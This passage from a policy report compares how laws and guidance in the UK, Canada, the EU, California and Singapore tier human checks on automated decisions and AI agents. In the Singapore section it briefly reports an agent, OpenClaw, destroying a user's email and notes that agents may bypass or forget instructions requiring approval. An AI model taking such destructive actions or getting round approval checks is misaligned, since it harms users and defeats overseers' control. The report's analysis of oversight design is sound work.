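The bank must also tell the customer about the delay. The consumer group Which? notes in *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected* that the draft required banks to give their reasons and explain what they needed from the customer. The draft also made the bank liable for consequences of the delay, even if it never made the payment.

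Under these conditions, the bank may hold a payment only to find something out, often by talking to the customer. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* reports that the minister responsible, when announcing the draft, spoke of giving banks and police time to "break the fraudster’s spell before money is sent". A victim who has spent an hour on the phone with a criminal may think differently about the payment two days later, after talking to the bank or a relative.

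This standard is tiered because it requires reasonable grounds, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much that requirement matters. Suppose a payment is worth £5,000, a hold stops half of all frauds, and holding a genuine payment causes £50 of trouble. If one suspicious payment in five is fraudulent, holding a suspicious payment prevents an expected £500 of losses and causes an expected £40 of trouble. If the bank held every £5,000 payment and one in 10,000 was fraudulent, each hold would prevent an expected 25p of losses and cause almost £50 of trouble. With these numbers, a hold is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above about 2%.

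The £50 is an average, and some delays do far more harm. A buyer whose deposit arrives three days late could lose a house, and no later payment would bring it back. Which? supports the rule but warns that banks must avoid holding up legitimate payments. Making banks liable for delays helps, because a bank that had to repay only fraud victims would have a reason to hold too many payments. Liability also gives banks a reason to contact customers quickly instead of using the full 72 hours.

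To set its threshold for holding payments, a bank needs to know how much money its holds kept from criminals, how many genuine payments they delayed and for how long, and how many frauds it never suspected. The number of payments held would not show whether the rule works.

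## What laws and official guidance require

Laws on automated decisions more often classify whole systems than individual decisions. Someone decides once, before the software goes into use, how closely people must supervise it, and every decision it makes then gets the same check. By contrast, a UK bank that suspects fraud decides whether to hold that particular payment.

### Canada's four levels

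Canada's federal government has a rule that defines its tiers partly by reversibility. Since April 2019, departments that use software to make or support decisions about people's rights or interests, such as whether someone gets a benefit, have had to score the software first. The score puts it in one of four levels. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version that applied before the latest amendments, describes them as follows:

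| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Human involvement in each decision | Who approves the system before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Reversible and brief | None required | Nobody |
| **II** | Likely reversible and short-term | None required | Nobody |
| **III** | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person takes part at set points and makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
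| **IV** | Irreversible and perpetual | The same as Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The step from Level II to Level III matters most for individual decisions. Level IV adds more senior approval for the system but no stronger check on its decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same human involvement at the top two levels as of November 2026.

The directive sets requirements by level, and every decision a system makes is subject to the requirements of that system's level. If a department puts a benefits system in Level II, the software can renew one person's payments and cut off another's without anyone looking at either decision. In Level III, an officer must make both decisions. A department that wanted to check only the terminations would have to do so voluntarily or build a separate system for them.

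Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making was last amended on 24 June 2025. Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the amendments aim for more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. A consultation draft, Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve even Level I and II systems, and that departments record every time a person overrode the software.

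### How departments score themselves

A system's level depends on its score on a questionnaire that the department fills in, not on the descriptions in the table. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. A system that scores more than half of the points goes into Level III, and one that scores more than three-quarters goes into Level IV.

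Questions about the effects on people, including how long they last and whether they are reversible, are worth at most 52 points, or 31% of the total, while questions about data are worth 55. A system with the worst possible effects and no other risk points would therefore be in Level II, which does not require a person to take part in the decision. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly score points elsewhere, but it would need about 34 more points to reach Level III.

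Good precautions can also lower a system's level. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection takes 15% off the system's risk score. A system with 95 risk points (56%, Level III) would then have about 81 (48%, Level II), and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Some of these measures may well prevent errors, but consulting experts doesn't make a wrongful refusal easier to undo.

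Most worryingly, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. So if it doesn't know whether a decision can be reversed, it would score the decision as though reversing it were easy. A cautious sorting rule for agents instead puts unknown actions in the strict tier. Departments do have to repeat the assessment before launch, when they should know more.

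The two outside checks are that departments must publish their assessments and independent experts must review systems in Levels II to IV. But if a department wrongly scores a system as Level I, the system skips the review that might have exposed the mistake. The 2024 draft proposed that reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system.

No published audit appears to have rescored a sample of systems to see how often departments rated them too low. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the government's public register of AI systems, notes that the value of impact assessments depends on institutions' incentives and how they carry out the assessments. An audit should be feasible, since the assessments are public. The immigration department alone had published seven by December 2023, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question.

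### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act also sorts systems, but mostly by listing uses. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and assessing asylum claims. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. A system with a listed use can be excluded from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

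When the European Commission considers adding a use to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Article 7 requires it to take into account how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome, and not to treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Whether anyone can reverse a particular decision doesn't change a system's category.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. This is weaker than Canada's Level III because it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Someone could comply by watching a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, provided the oversight suited the system's risks.

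Article 14(5) is much stricter. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This check applies to each individual action, with no threshold. It doesn't apply to software that only confirms someone's claimed identity, such as a passport gate. EU or national law can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

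The word "separately" should stop the second checker from copying the first. But under the Act's introductory text, it may be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications, and those logs wouldn't show whether the second person looked at the first one's answer. Two checkers with the same blurred photograph could also make the same mistake, as Citibank's approvers did, unless the second has other evidence, such as where the suspect was that day.

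None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Decisions with significant effects

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sorts decisions by how they affect a person. Law & More's *Automated decision-making* explains that Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene.

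Reversibility isn't part of this test, although duration can affect what counts as significant. Mike (2026) distinguishes failing to be selected in a single transaction, which he considers below the threshold, from being flagged or moved down a ranking in a way that limits future opportunities. For example, a driver passed over for one job suffers a small, one-time loss, while a lowered rating may harm the driver for months.

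The right to human intervention also works best for reversible decisions, because people usually ask for a review after the software has decided. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, a reviewer can approve it a week later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a person at the end. *When is a decision automated* gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which software assessed families' risk but did not make the decisions. Thousands of families went into debt, and authorities took more than 1,000 children into care. The EU's Court of Justice has since made Article 22 harder to avoid, ruling in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

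Canada's directive covers even software that only gives an officer a score or a summary, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive would therefore cover a system like the Dutch one in most departments, but it doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit.

Regulators have tried to define a real human check. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), starts with whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome. California's privacy rules, as summarised in Mondaq's *Automated decision making under the microscope*, also require the reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output. These conditions are sensible but not enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had full authority to refuse a command,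 and most still approved a dangerous one.

Quebec's law is closer to a uniform standard. It has no significance threshold, so any decision about a person that software makes alone from personal information triggers the same duties, according to Blakes (2026). This avoids disputes about which decisions are significant. The organisation must notify the person and, on request, explain the decision and let them put their case to someone who can review it. Reviews are needed only when people object, so the workload is manageable even at high volume. But a decision goes unchecked if the person doesn't read or understand the notice.

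### Checking refusals but not approvals

Under some rules, the required check depends on whether the decision grants or restricts what a person asked for. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, but software can approve a request without one.

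Requiring review only of refusals protects patients from wrongful refusals but leaves approvals of unnecessary treatment unchecked. The opposite rule would protect the insurer's money but leave wrongful refusals uncorrected. Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 requests, 900 of them for necessary treatment. The software would wrongly refuse 45 of those 900 and wrongly approve 20 of the other 100. A clinician corrects two-thirds of the errors in the decisions she reviews and adds none of her own.

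| | Clinician reviews refusals | Clinician reviews approvals |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests she reads** | 125 | 875 |
| **Necessary treatments refused** | 15 | 45 |
| **Unnecessary treatments approved** | 20 | 7 |

With these invented numbers, reviewing refusals takes a seventh of the work of reviewing approvals and leaves fewer errors in total. Errors are also much more common among the refusals (45 in 125) than among the approvals (20 in 875), so she is less likely to stop looking for them. The benefit depends on her disagreeing with the software when it is wrong. If she signs whatever it recommends, the law prevents none of the 45 wrongful refusals.

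Whether a decision approves or refuses treatment is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. An insurer can reverse a refusal on appeal, if the patient's condition allows the wait, but nobody can undo an unnecessary operation. A better argument for the California rule is that the patient's own doctor has already judged the treatment necessary. An approval is consistent with that judgement, but software that refused treatment on its own would be overruling the only clinician involved.

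Canada's directive has a milder version of the same idea. At its higher levels, a department must explain its reasons to anyone it refuses a benefit or service, but doesn't have to give the same explanation to someone whose application succeeds.

### Singapore's guidance for AI agents

The laws above were mostly written for software that makes decisions about people, and are hard to apply to an agent that deletes a database. Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, IMDA, has published guidance on agents themselves. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) tells organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, including for "Irreversible actions e.g. permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments". It also recommends approval for high-stakes decisions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work.

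Under IMDA's guidance, reversibility affects both whether an organisation should use an agent for a task at all and which of the agent's actions need approval. The guidance sorts individual actions, but its list would put sending a customer a misspelt reminder in the same tier as deleting a company's records.

One of the framework's examples is Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them:

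| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| **30%** | Updates to accounting categories, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| **10%** | Changes to live systems, security and permissions | Nothing |

The top tier is stricter than human approval, because the agent can't act at all. Sorting by type of request can still put irreversible actions in the bottom tier. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, that person will still know what they read after the access is withdrawn.

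Some of IMDA's advice fits the evidence from earlier cases well. After studying OpenClaw, the agent that trashed Summer Yue's email, IMDA recommended enforcing approvals in the system rather than in the agent's instructions, which the agent may bypass or forget. It also advises refusing actions by default when no reviewer is available, and makes no exception for urgent ones such as locking out an intruder.

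Other parts of IMDA's guidance have less support. IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written justification before high-risk decisions, but requiring doctors to enter a reason for overriding a drug alert had no detectable benefit. IMDA also suggests that a low refusal rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but that rate alone isn't enough to tell whether reviewers are careless, and the same is true of Claude Code's approval rate.

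Canada, by contrast, was still consulting the public in July 2026 on how to regulate AI agents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026).

### Legal force and evidence

| Rule | Who must follow it | Support for its tiers or checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Canada's directive** | Most federal departments, but not companies | Consultation and what officials consider best practice |
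| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Makers of high-risk systems and, for double verification, their users, from December 2027 | Reasoning about how serious a wrong biometric match can be |
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Organisations that the GDPR covers, now | A principle about individual rights |
| **SB 1120** | Health insurers in California, now | A judgement about who should make medical decisions |
| **Singapore's framework** | Nobody: it is advice | Company examples and feedback from more than 60 companies |

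None of these rules is based on a measured comparison of tiered and uniform checking. That matters more for Singapore's framework, which aims to prevent harm, than for rules about rights, since a person may be entitled to a human decision even if software makes fewer mistakes. The framework's account of Dayos reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees from replacing an older ticketing product, but no error rate for any tier.

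Canada could produce better evidence at little extra cost. If departments kept the override records proposed in the 2024 draft and had officers review a random sample of Level II decisions, the government could compare how often people corrected the software at each level. A high rate of corrections at Level II would suggest that the questionnaire was assigning systems too low a level.
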